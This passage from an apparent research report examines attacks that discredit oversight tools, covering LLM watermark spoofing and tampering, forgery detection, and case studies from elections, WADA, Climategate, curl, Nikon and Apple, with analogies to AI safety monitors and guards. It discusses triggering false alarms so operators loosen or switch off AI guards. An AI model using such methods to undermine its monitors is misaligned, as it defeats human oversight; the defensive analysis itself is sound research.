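### Putting harmful words in a model's mouth

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of copying a watermark in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They collected watermarked answers from a chat version of Llama 2, which refused every harmful question in their test, and used those answers to train a second model that was already less likely to refuse. The second model answered 71% of the harmful questions, and its answers tended to carry Llama 2's watermark.

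The copied watermark was fairly weak. About one in 500 ordinary texts would match the victim's pattern as closely as a typical harmful answer did. A detector with a threshold of one in 30,000 would not have flagged more than half of those answers. But a journalist or a court might find a one-in-500 match convincing, especially if nobody explained that forgery was possible.

Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks to detect AI-written text, but not to blame a particular model for it. If institutions followed that advice, spoofing would do much less harm, but they could no longer use watermarks to hold developers responsible for what their models write, which is one of the reasons for having them. *DITTO* (2025), a later spoofing attack that also trains a model on watermarked text, notes that researchers have still paid less attention to forging watermarks than to removing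 them.

Editing genuine watermarked output takes less work than copying the watermark's pattern. Developers design watermarks to survive small changes so that a user can't remove one by swapping a few words, but this means the watermark also survives when an attacker changes a few words to reverse the meaning. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text praising a prize-winner, which an attacker turned into an insult. The share of green words, which the watermark favors, fell only from 95% to 85%.

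They also inserted hate speech into watermarked text and measured how well detectors could still tell it from unwatermarked text. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random watermarked text a higher score than a random unwatermarked one, so guessing would score 50%. Detectors for four existing watermarks scored between 96% and 100%. They were working as designed, and would have attributed the hate speech to the model.

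A similar attack on images makes a real photograph look artificial. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attacker who uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photo. The tool correctly adds a watermark and a signed record of the edit. A basic checker might then label the picture only as AI-generated or modified, while a better one would show the original and the small area that changed. The basic checker presents a correct result misleadingly, so the operator can fix the problem without replacing the watermark. The same document reports that people increasingly use detection results to dismiss authentic content.

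### Telling forged watermarks from real ones

Gloaguen and colleagues found that forged watermarks leave traces. A forger learns the pattern from a limited sample of the model's output, so it picks green tokens more reliably in common phrases than in rare ones. The real generator has the key, so it doesn't need a sample. Their test checks whether a text's green tokens correlate with how common its phrases are, after adjusting for the correlation that genuine text can also show.

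| Length of text | Forged text identified when the test wrongly rejects about 1% of genuine text |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

The ranges cover two forging methods and several watermark settings. The test is reliable with 3,000 tokens, or a little over 2,000 words. A damaging screenshot usually contains much less text, although an investigator can combine several texts from the same source.

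Suppose a developer examines 1,000 harmful texts of 500 tokens each, all bearing its watermark, and 100 of them are forgeries. The test would identify between 16 and 62 of the forgeries, but would also mislabel as forgeries about 9 of the 900 texts that the developer's model wrote. Only someone with the watermark's key can run the test, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's account, and a developer whose model wrote something terrible has a motive to call it a forgery.

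The test also depends on the key staying secret, since a forger with the key leaves no such traces. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a second watermark, with its own key, that can still identify the source after the first key leaks. Gloaguen and colleagues also warn that a forger who learns the pattern more adaptively might avoid leaving traces.

Genuine text that an attacker has edited needs a different solution. An and colleagues designed a watermark that depends on the meaning of the whole text, so it survives a paraphrase but disappears when the meaning changes. After they inserted hate speech, the detector's AUC fell to between 19% and 34%, and it no longer attributed the text to the model. This protects the developer's reputation, but it also means that anyone can remove the watermark by changing the text's meaning.

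*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) was designed to identify the tampering itself. It uses two watermark signals that agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text. Its average AUC was 0.93 for detecting malicious insertions and 0.87 for determining whether the malicious text came from the model or from someone who later edited its output. Older watermarks did little better than guessing, but they were not designed for this task.

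An institution would get worse results than those averages. When Li and colleagues allowed a 5% false positive rate, their method detected between 26% and 78% of the altered texts, depending on the model and the type of writing. A developer that checks millions of texts could not tolerate that many false positives, and a stricter setting would miss more of the altered texts.

Two watermark designs would give investigators more evidence. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a watermark that survives editing with one that breaks easily, so the detector can report that a text is intact, that somebody has tampered with it, or that it has no watermark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes a detector that also identifies the original text from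 which a flagged one derives. Anyone who can see both versions can judge what changed and rely less on the developer's word.

Attackers can adapt to the design they face, however. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who reads how a watermark works and then chooses whether to erase or forge it. Every existing watermark in the comparison failed. The paper's own design did better, but still lost about half its signal, compared with two-thirds for the best alternative. Publishing a design so that others can assess it therefore also helps attackers choose a method. As of November 2026, a text watermark alone is weak evidence that a particular model wrote a particular harmful sentence.

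### From misfires to abandonment

None of these studies observed anyone giving up a safeguard. Nelson and colleagues measured misclassified mail and judged, reasonably, that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter, but they did not observe any users. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may disable safety mechanisms, but their users were simulated and could not do so. The watermark studies measured how detectors classify text and did not examine whether any developer or platform would stop using a detector.

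This kind of attack is most plausible against a spam filter, because the person who loses the mail can also switch off the filter. With an AI guard, the user suffers the false refusals, but the operator decides whether to keep it. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme lasted for years partly because the people harmed by its errors were not the ones running it, and an AI company could be similarly slow to react. But a company could also react faster than a government, since its customers can move to a competitor.

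Operators may respond to a severe misfire by repairing the guard rather than losing trust in it. If a guard suddenly refuses 97% of requests, its operator will probably suspect a fault or an attack before concluding that the guard was always useless. Zhang, Xiong and Mao point out that manually inspecting the user's software and configuration files would remove the threat. A modest rise in false alarms would be harder to trace to an attacker, and staff might respond by raising the alarm threshold.

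Researchers could test this by exposing teams that run a guard to deliberately triggered false alarms and telling only half the teams that an attack is possible. They would then record which teams investigate, loosen the settings or switch the guard off.

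## Cases of false or misleading claims against oversight systems

The laboratory studies did not examine what happens after a misfire. Outside the laboratory, people have made false or misleading claims against working systems, and the institutions that ran those systems had to respond. The systems registered voters, policed doping in sport, measured global temperature and collected reports of software security flaws, but none of them checked AI. Most of the claims contained some truth, which made them harder to answer.

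### Voter data as proof of a hack

Much of the information on US voter rolls is for sale or public, so anyone can post a file of voters' names and addresses and falsely claim to have hacked the system that holds them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Cast Doubt* (2020) that foreign actors and criminals might do this. They repeated the warning in *Just So You Know* (2024) and said that such false claims had become one of the most common tactics for undermining confidence in elections.

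The agencies admitted that hackers had obtained voter registration data in recent years. But copying a record does not change it, and the agencies had no information suggesting that any cyberattack had stopped an election or compromised a ballot. Someone can get a file of voter records almost as easily without a hack as with one, so by the earlier formula for belief, the file should barely change anyone's confidence in the system.

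The agencies thought the people behind these claims wanted to discredit elections, but neither warning names those people or estimates how many voters believed the claims. The warnings are evidence that officials saw the tactic often, but they are not evidence that it worked.

Both warnings advised voters to rely on state and local election officials for accurate information. That advice helps people who already trust those officials, but someone who suspects them of hiding a hack has little reason to believe their denial. Paper ballots and audits can give such a person better evidence than a denial.

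Election officials also prepared the public for ordinary faults. Axios' *Get ready for the "perception" election hacks* reported that on election day in 2024, officials expected some polling places to open late or lose power and said they had plans for it. A voter who has heard this is less likely to mistake a power cut for sabotage. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, explanations of this kind also preserved trust.

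Someone could use the same trick against an AI company by posting genuine logs from its monitor and claiming to have taken control of the monitor. The logs might have come from a careless contractor, and having them would not prove that anyone could change the monitor's decisions. But monitor logs are not for sale, as voter rolls are, so leaked logs would be better evidence of some kind of breach than a copy of the voter rolls.

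### A staged break-in before the 2020 election

In October 2020, a group of hackers combined a real theft with a fake one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2021), the group included two Iranian men, Seyyed Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, who worked for a company that had provided services to the Iranian government. The group tried to break into about 11 state voter websites. In one state, they used a badly configured system to download information on more than 100,000 voters.

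The hackers then made a video that appeared to show someone breaking into state voter websites and using the stolen data to create fraudulent absentee ballots through a federal programme for military and overseas voters. They had staged the break-ins on their own server, using real records from the only state whose data they had stolen, and the federal programme would not have allowed the fraud.

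They posed as volunteers from the Proud Boys, an American nationalist group, and sent the video to Republican members of Congress, people connected with Donald Trump's campaign, White House advisers and journalists. In the accompanying message, they claimed that the Democratic Party was about to exploit "serious security vulnerabilities" to edit postal ballots and register nonexistent voters.

Tens of thousands of registered Democrats received a different message under the same false name. The senders threatened them with violence unless they changed party and voted for Trump, and claimed to have access to "the entire voting infrastructure" and said they would know how each person voted. The message also included the recipient's correct name and street address, which could easily lead a frightened reader to believe the rest.

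So each party heard a different story about why the system was unsafe, and both stories relied on the same small theft for credibility. Pointing out that voter data is mostly public is not a complete reply, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* describes the stolen information as confidential. If an official had said that nothing was stolen, the hackers could have proved the official wrong. The accurate answer was that the hackers had copied some records but could not use them to cast or alter votes.

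Prosecutors say the aim was to undermine voters' confidence and sow discord. Iranian officials called the accusations baseless. The Anchorage Daily News reported in *US indicts two Iranian hackers over 2020 election misinformation campaign* (2021) that both men were believed to be in Iran and were unlikely to appear in an American court soon. The account of the video therefore rests on allegations that are unusually detailed but untested at trial.

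Government officials quickly accused Iran of the email campaign at an evening news conference before the election, according to CBS News' *2 Iranian hackers charged with threatening U.S. voters in 2020* (2021). They also disclosed that military and intelligence agencies had acted against the operation. The hackers had separately entered the network of a media company that supplied publishing software to dozens of newspapers, and had tested whether they could alter articles. The FBI warned the company, and the hackers failed when they tried to log in again the day after the election. If they had succeeded, they might have published claims of fraud under the names of real newspapers while states were still counting votes.

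To refute the claim, officials had to explain why the supposed ballot fraud was impossible, not just name Iran. The indictment, which describes how the hackers staged the video, became public a year after the vote.

Nobody appears to have measured how the operation affected confidence in the election. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of prominent Americans making similar claims to much larger audiences. The federal programme for overseas voters stayed in use, so by the stricter definition the attack failed.

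An AI company would struggle to copy parts of this response because it has no intelligence service to identify the sender of a forged video within days. It could more easily check whether the claim is true.

### Athletes' medical records

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) coordinates drug testing in international sport. In July 2016 it published a report by an independent investigator, who found that the Russian state had subverted drug tests around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Sports bodies then excluded 111 Russian athletes from the summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, and the Paralympic committee banned the entire Russian team.

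The attack on WADA came soon after these decisions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*, somebody began scanning WADA's network for weaknesses on the day the report appeared. A week later, one day after the International Olympic Committee (IOC) let sports federations exclude Russians, the hackers tried to overwhelm WADA's website with traffic. In August they obtained an IOC official's login and used it to get the medical records of athletes at the Rio Games.

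On 13 September a group calling itself "Fancy Bear" published the first records. In a press release the same day, WADA (2016) confirmed the breach and blamed Russian cyber-espionage. A second batch followed a day later and, according to WADA (2016), covered 25 athletes from eight countries, including ten Americans and one Russian. In total, the hackers released private information on about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.

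Most of the attention went to therapeutic use exemptions, which let athletes with medical conditions take otherwise prohibited substances. The exemptions were real, but the claim that athletes who held them were cheating with WADA's permission was misleading. Cycling Weekly's *WADA explains how Fancy Bears hackers got into athletes' confidential medical files* pointed out that an exemption is not evidence of wrongdoing.

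The hackers also altered some of the documents. WADA announced in October that not everything they had released matched its database, as SecurityWeek reported at the time. Publishing the real medical records would have exposed the altered ones, but medical records are confidential, so WADA instead asked the people affected to report any inaccuracies. An AI company would face the same problem if someone circulated altered monitor logs that contained customers' conversations.

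In October 2018 US prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* states that one goal of the alleged hacking was to "undermine, retaliate against, and otherwise delegitimize" the anti-doping organisations that had exposed Russian doping. The charges are allegations, and Russia has denied involvement. If the charges are true, this is the closest known match for a discrediting attack, because the attackers targeted watchdogs in response to their findings and tried to damage their reputations.

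The case also shows how much work such an attack can involve. The prosecutors say the officers exchanged messages with about 186 reporters over two years, then used the group's social media accounts to promote the resulting articles. Much of the damage depended on journalists reporting on documents that were mostly genuine.

Some of those documents raised a fair question about whether doctors and teams were abusing the exemptions. After a wider inquiry into doping, a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2018 that the cycling team Sky had used drugs within WADA's rules to improve performance and not just to treat illness. The team rejected that conclusion.

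WADA secured the compromised account and hired a security firm to investigate. By 5 October the firm had completed about 90% of its analysis and had found no sign that the hackers had reached the rest of the database, according to TNT Sports' *WADA*. A WADA statement that Infobae (2021) republished gave the dates of the intrusions and listed the later leaks. Publishing these details was useful because a report that hackers entered the anti-doping database sounds much worse if it doesn't mention that they copied only the records available to one account.

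WADA kept both the exemptions and the database. The IOC still banned Russia's team from the 2018 Winter Olympics and admitted only individual Russians under a neutral flag. No published survey seems to have measured whether the leak reduced trust in WADA. Even if it did, no single disillusioned official could have shut the system down, because governments and sports organisations fund WADA jointly and many separate bodies apply its rules, a protection that a company's internal monitor usually lacks.

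### The climate emails

In November 2009 somebody copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. The unit maintains one of the main records of global temperature. Governments were due to meet about three weeks later in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement.

As in the WADA case, the material was genuine and the dispute was over what it meant. The most quoted email was written in 1999 by Phil Jones, who later became the unit's director. He mentioned a "trick" used "to hide the decline". Critics claimed that scientists had concealed a fall in temperature. The decline was in tree-ring measurements, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. After about 1960, some of these measurements fell while thermometers showed warming. On a graph for the cover of a report, Jones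 had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings.

Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led the most detailed inquiry, which reported in July 2010. It found that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. But it found the graph misleading, because Jones had joined two kinds of data in it without explanation, and it criticised the unit for not being open with people who asked for its data. Britain's information regulator had already concluded that the university mishandled freedom of information requests. A parliamentary committee and a panel of scientists also investigated and found no dishonesty.

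The university had commissioned Russell's inquiry, and critics complained that it was not independent enough. But anyone who distrusted Russell's team could repeat one part of its work. The team downloaded temperature readings from public sources, wrote its own program to process them and got results similar to the unit's, all in less than two days.

It is still unknown who took the emails. The police closed their investigation in 2012 after concluding that an outsider had carried out a sophisticated attack over the internet. They found no evidence that university staff were involved. The timing suggests that the leaker wanted to influence the Copenhagen meeting. In 2013 an anonymous person who claimed to be the leaker wrote that they had acted alone, without payment, and believed that climate policy was harming the poor. Nobody has verified this account.

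Here, unlike in the election and anti-doping cases, researchers tried to measure the loss of trust. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and early 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists as a source of information about it also fell. The emails were only one possible reason. Others were a severe economic slump, an unusually cold winter and less news coverage of climate change.

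The researchers did conclude that the emails had a significant effect. They found that trust fell mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject. Prior views also mattered in the survey experiments on election fraud.

The effect may not have lasted. *Public interest in climate change over the past decade and the effects of the 'climategate' media event* (Anderegg and Goldsmith, 2014) found that internet searches for terms associated with climate scepticism rose sharply after the leak, but found no effects lasting more than a few months. Search frequency is a poor measure of distrust, however, since a person can stop reading about a scandal and remain suspicious.

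The later survey took place before the main inquiries had reported, so it measured opinion while the accusations were largely unanswered. Russell's report came eight months after the leak. The institution was eventually cleared of dishonesty, but that would have made no difference to an attacker whose target was a meeting three weeks after the leak.

Jones stepped aside during the inquiry and returned to a research post afterwards. The unit continued its work, and governments kept using its temperature record. They also had records from other organisations that showed much the same warming, which made it harder to argue that the evidence depended on one team's honesty. A company that runs a single monitor and keeps the only copy of its logs has no independent records to show doubters.

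### False vulnerability reports at curl

Like many software projects, curl invites outsiders to report security flaws in its code. The inbox for these reports works somewhat like a monitor, in that each report is an alarm and a small team has to decide which alarms are correct. People overloaded the project with these reports, apparently without intending to discredit anything.

From April 2019, curl paid for correct vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. In the early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find each real flaw.

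Some of the false reports were elaborate. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that Stenberg recounted in a conference talk. The report announced a new attack on curl and included what looked like technical evidence from a test, but the function it blamed did not exist in curl and the test output was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

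Stenberg calls this "terror reporting" but blames money and careless use of AI, not a plot. Asking a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound horrible takes almost no effort, and a reward of up to $10,000 makes it worth trying. Stenberg did suspect some reporters of bad faith, and according to curl's official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems. But these people wanted to be paid, so they needed the programme to continue, just as someone subverting a tool needs it to stay in use. Their reports still helped to end it.

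Money is a plausible but incomplete explanation. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other projects with rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. At the same conference, a member of another project said that its reports had increased by 600% although it had never offered a reward. Stenberg acknowledged that explanations of why curl suffered more than others were still speculative.

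The team first tried milder measures. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. It also ridiculed them in public, with some success. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying rewards and moved report submissions from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code.

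| Period | Reports arriving | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | What curl did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% | Paid rewards |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Below 5% | Tried declarations, bans and ridicule |
| February 2026 | Fewer | Not reported | Ended rewards and moved to GitHub |
| March to June 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% in April | Returned to HackerOne without rewards |
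| July 2026 | None accepted | – | Closed the inbox |
| First week of August 2026 | Seven | One of the seven | Reopened |

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that reports did become less frequent in February, although some junk still arrived. The team had trouble with GitHub's system, which could not publish rejected reports or label them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake, and on 1 March the project went back to HackerOne. Soon afterwards reports came faster than ever, but most of them were good.

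Stenberg does not credit the end of the rewards for this improvement. When somebody asked what curl had changed, the answer, posted under the username bagder (2026), was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". *High-Quality Chaos* reports that people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. That supports the explanation that AI tools had improved, since those projects had not all changed their rules in the same month. Ending the rewards may still have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

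### The pause in July

The team remained under strain even after the reports improved. By April, a new report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described in late May spending almost every working day on the reports and worrying about colleagues. Halfway to its next release, the project already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce.

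The team then closed the inbox from 1 July to 3 August. It still served customers with paid support contracts and left its public list of ordinary bugs open. Anyone else who found a security flaw had to wait. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that if there was an emergency, "we get to read about it in August".

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us*, on the day the inbox reopened, that the month had gone well. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. No emergency arose. No worried company bought a support contract, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not concerned, though some may not have noticed the pause. It was still unknown whether attackers had gained anything, but Stenberg doubted it.

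The team had also feared that many saved-up reports would arrive at once when the pause ended. At the earlier rate, more than 30 would have arrived during the pause. Only seven came in the first week after it, about as many as in an ordinary week before the pause, and one of them described a new vulnerability of low severity (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). It is unclear where the missing reports went. Other projects that Stenberg helps with had stayed open in July and had seen little slowdown.

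This account comes from someone who badly needed the rest, and a month is a short time. If an attacker had used a flaw that somebody would otherwise have reported in July, the project might not have found out for a long time, if ever. Similarly, a manager who switches off a monitor might not find out what it would have caught.

The curl team cut back its reporting system twice in 2026, in January because too many reports were false and in July because there were too many reports overall. In July, a healthy share were correct and many of the others described real bugs. A tool with high precision can therefore still fall out of use, since reviewers can run out of time even for true alarms. Somebody who wanted to shut down such a reporting system could send many accurate reports of trivial flaws, and the team would have no good grounds for banning them. There is no sign that anyone did this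 to curl. AI companies that invite outsiders to report weaknesses in their safeguards could face the same pressure, although they can pay more people to read the reports.

The flood of reports continued in the autumn. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, so he limits it to problems below high severity. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level. In the autumn, however, curl fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with the company's scanning service and reported it.

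## Cases in which a real flaw was exposed

WADA and the election officials could partly refute the claims against them. When the flaw is real, an institution has to repair the tool, keep using it as it is, or give it up. Nikon, Apple, the police supplier Cellebrite and a number of universities all faced this choice between 2021 and 2026 and chose differently. Nikon's signed photographs and the universities' detectors of AI-written text resemble the oversight tools that AI companies use. Apple's and Cellebrite's tools examined what people kept on their phones, so those two cases mainly illustrate how institutions react.

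### Nikon's signed photographs

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach content credentials to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and other users who need highly trustworthy pictures. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would also sign a picture it had not taken.

A camera that signs photographs uses a stored secret key to compute a signature from the image and the record of how it was made. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a protected part of the file has changed. A certificate identifies the device or program that the public key belongs to, and C2PA, the industry coalition behind the standard, keeps a list of the organisations it trusts to issue certificates.

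A valid signature proves that a certain key signed a certain file, but not that the camera signs only what came through its own lens. Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign another camera's picture without breaking the cryptography, by using its multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one. The mode accepted a picture from a second camera that had no signing feature, and the Z6 III signed the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the signed picture, which read "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the standard online check. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

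Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate means that nobody should trust it any longer, so early users' genuine photographs lost their credentials too.

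Neither step fully stopped the forgeries. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension prevented new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. Revocation only works if the program used to verify a picture checks whether the certificate is still valid, and the available programs did so only if the user turned that check on. When Horshack turned it on, the forged pictures failed. He then asked the developers of one verification tool to turn the check on by default.

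Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, traced the omission to the standard, which makes the revocation check optional out of concern for privacy. The standard permits checking only by asking about one certificate at a time, so whoever answers can learn which certificate somebody is interested in. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids, would protect privacy better because the program could search it on the user's own computer.

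The effect was still visible in April 2026. Adobe's checking tool reported that the pug picture's signature was valid, another approved tool reported that it was invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Someone passing off a forgery could cite Adobe's result, and someone trying to discredit content credentials could present both results without exaggerating.

Horshack's discovery concerned one mode of one camera, but it drew attention to a weakness in how programs check pictures from every manufacturer. Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses. They could replace the date on a signed picture without the tools detecting the change, and could alter the location recorded by one of Google's phones. A picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file.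 This last fault is the most useful to someone who wants to dismiss authentic images, and it can occur without an attacker.

They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, but they called it a promising idea and proposed fixes. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in its January 2026 version. The next version, published in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

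The direct harm from Nikon's flaw was probably small. According to heise's *Photo news*, few fake photographs were likely to have circulated, because hardly anyone used the credentials yet. For the same reason, suspending the service did Nikon little harm, which may have made resuming it less urgent. Nikon had promised to announce the service's return, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported on 25 August that it was still off nearly a year later. Meanwhile, Nikon was preparing to add photo storage to the online platform that had issued the certificates.

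Canon kept using the C2PA standard after another manufacturer's failure. In May 2026 it began to offer news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa its own C2PA system, which covers two of its camera models (Canon, 2026). News agencies that wanted signed photographs therefore did not have to wait.

Nikon had faced a similar problem in 2011, when ElcomSoft, a Russian forensic software company, extracted the secret signing key from a Nikon camera and made forged pictures that Nikon's $500 verification software accepted as genuine. That flaw was more serious, because anyone with the key can sign any image without using the camera. ElcomSoft said it affected all nine of Nikon's then-current models with the feature. *Nikon Image Authentication Software Cracked, Rendered Useless* (Reagan, 2011) reproduces ElcomSoft's statement that Nikon "provided no meaningful response". Only ElcomSoft's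 side is public. In 2025, by contrast, Horshack himself praised Nikon for acting quickly and thoroughly. Nikon's revocation was the right response, because the signatures no longer proved anything, but Nikon has not finished the repair.

### Apple's plan to scan for abuse images

Apple announced on 5 August 2021 that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photograph into a hash, a short code computed from the image, and compare it with the hashes of images already identified by child protection organisations. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole code. Apple's NeuralHash was a perceptual hash, designed to give the same code even after a picture was resized, cropped or compressed. That tolerance is useful, but it also makes it easier to find a collision,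 which is a pair of unrelated images with the same code.

On 18 August a GitHub user published what they said was a working copy of NeuralHash, taken from Apple's software. Within hours someone else had produced a collision, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. An attacker might therefore send a person harmless-looking pictures that the phone would match to abuse images.

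Apple replied that the published copy was a generic version and that its design already allowed for collisions. Nothing would happen until an account had about 30 matches. A second, secret hash on Apple's servers would then recheck the images, and Apple's staff would review them before reporting anyone. The blog Educated Guesswork added that Apple kept the database of hashes secret, so an attacker would not know which hashes to imitate. But someone who already had an image in the database could compute its hash. The blog also pointed out that Apple had disclosed the second hash only after its original announcement.

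Outside experts disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought an attacker could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with "garbage images" until Apple learned to filter them out. Sending such images could also serve as an availability attack, though they would have had to get past the second hash to reach the reviewers.

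Accidental collisions were a smaller problem. Apple had reported three false matches in a test of 100 million photographs. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of one false match, and the system required 30 matches. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), the software developer Brad Dwyer checked this with 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a public collection. He found two pairs of different pictures with the same code, one of them a nail and a ski. His total of two trillion comparisons counted each pair twice, so the rate was about one in 500 billion pairs. He considered the result plausibly close to Apple's figure and said NeuralHash performed better than he expected.

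Collisions may be more common among the kind of picture Apple was looking for, although Dwyer thought they might be even rarer. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several collisions between different images of human faces after computing only about 65,000 hashes. That many images form about two billion pairs, so collisions were hundreds of times more common than in Dwyer's collection. Even so, someone with 10,000 pictures of faces, checked against a hypothetical database of 100,000 similar images, would expect only one or two false matches. The threshold of 30 would still protect most people from being flagged by accident, but with a much smaller margin than Apple's test implied.

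*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) also examined the opposite failure, and found that small changes to an image could alter its code and cause the system to miss it. The paper states that its authors wanted a better-informed debate about scanning people's devices and did not intend to harm Apple or its efforts against abuse images.

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, less than a month after announcing it. Its explanation, quoted in DW's *US* (2021), mentioned feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers, and others". According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, Apple told Wired in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, but did not say why. Apple gave its reasons in August 2023, when the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, threatened a public campaign against the company.

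In its reply, Apple (2023) wrote that it could not build the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It argued that scanning everyone's stored photographs would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It also warned that scanning could lead to mass surveillance, because a government might demand that Apple search for political or religious material, or extend the search to encrypted messages. Apple added that scanning systems make mistakes, and that other platforms had wrongly implicated parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

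Apple's letter does not mention hash collisions, the false matches that researchers had shown an attacker could create. Its example of a mistake involves innocent family photographs instead. Apple's two main objections would apply just as much to a scanner that never made an error, and a government that wanted to find dissidents would prefer an accurate scanner.

The order of events also suggests that privacy mattered more. The day after the first collision, civil rights organisations from around the world urged Apple to drop the plan in a letter published by the ACLU (2021). They objected to surveillance and censorship, and a coalition that broad is very unlikely to have formed in a day in response to a GitHub post. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices for an undisclosed purpose, so Apple apparently considered the hash itself to be of some use.

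On the other hand, the collisions made the theoretical worry about innocent people being framed visible to anyone, about two weeks before Apple postponed the plan. Apple cited feedback from researchers, among others. The 2023 letter was also a public defence written two years later, and it may not list every reason for the decision. The flaw probably strengthened opponents who already had a better argument. An attacker could benefit from the same situation, since exposing a modest flaw does more damage to a tool that influential people already want to stop.

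Apple pointed the Heat Initiative to Communication Safety, a feature that warns children when they receive or try to send nude images. It runs on the device, and Apple does not see the pictures. It is useful, but it does not do the original task of looking for known abuse images in iCloud accounts.

People who wanted the scanning have since taken Apple to court. In July 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse images on iCloud, saying that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). A separate case brought by West Virginia was continuing in a state court that month (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026). Abandoning an oversight tool can therefore lead to lawsuits, even if the tool was never used.

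### Signal and Cellebrite

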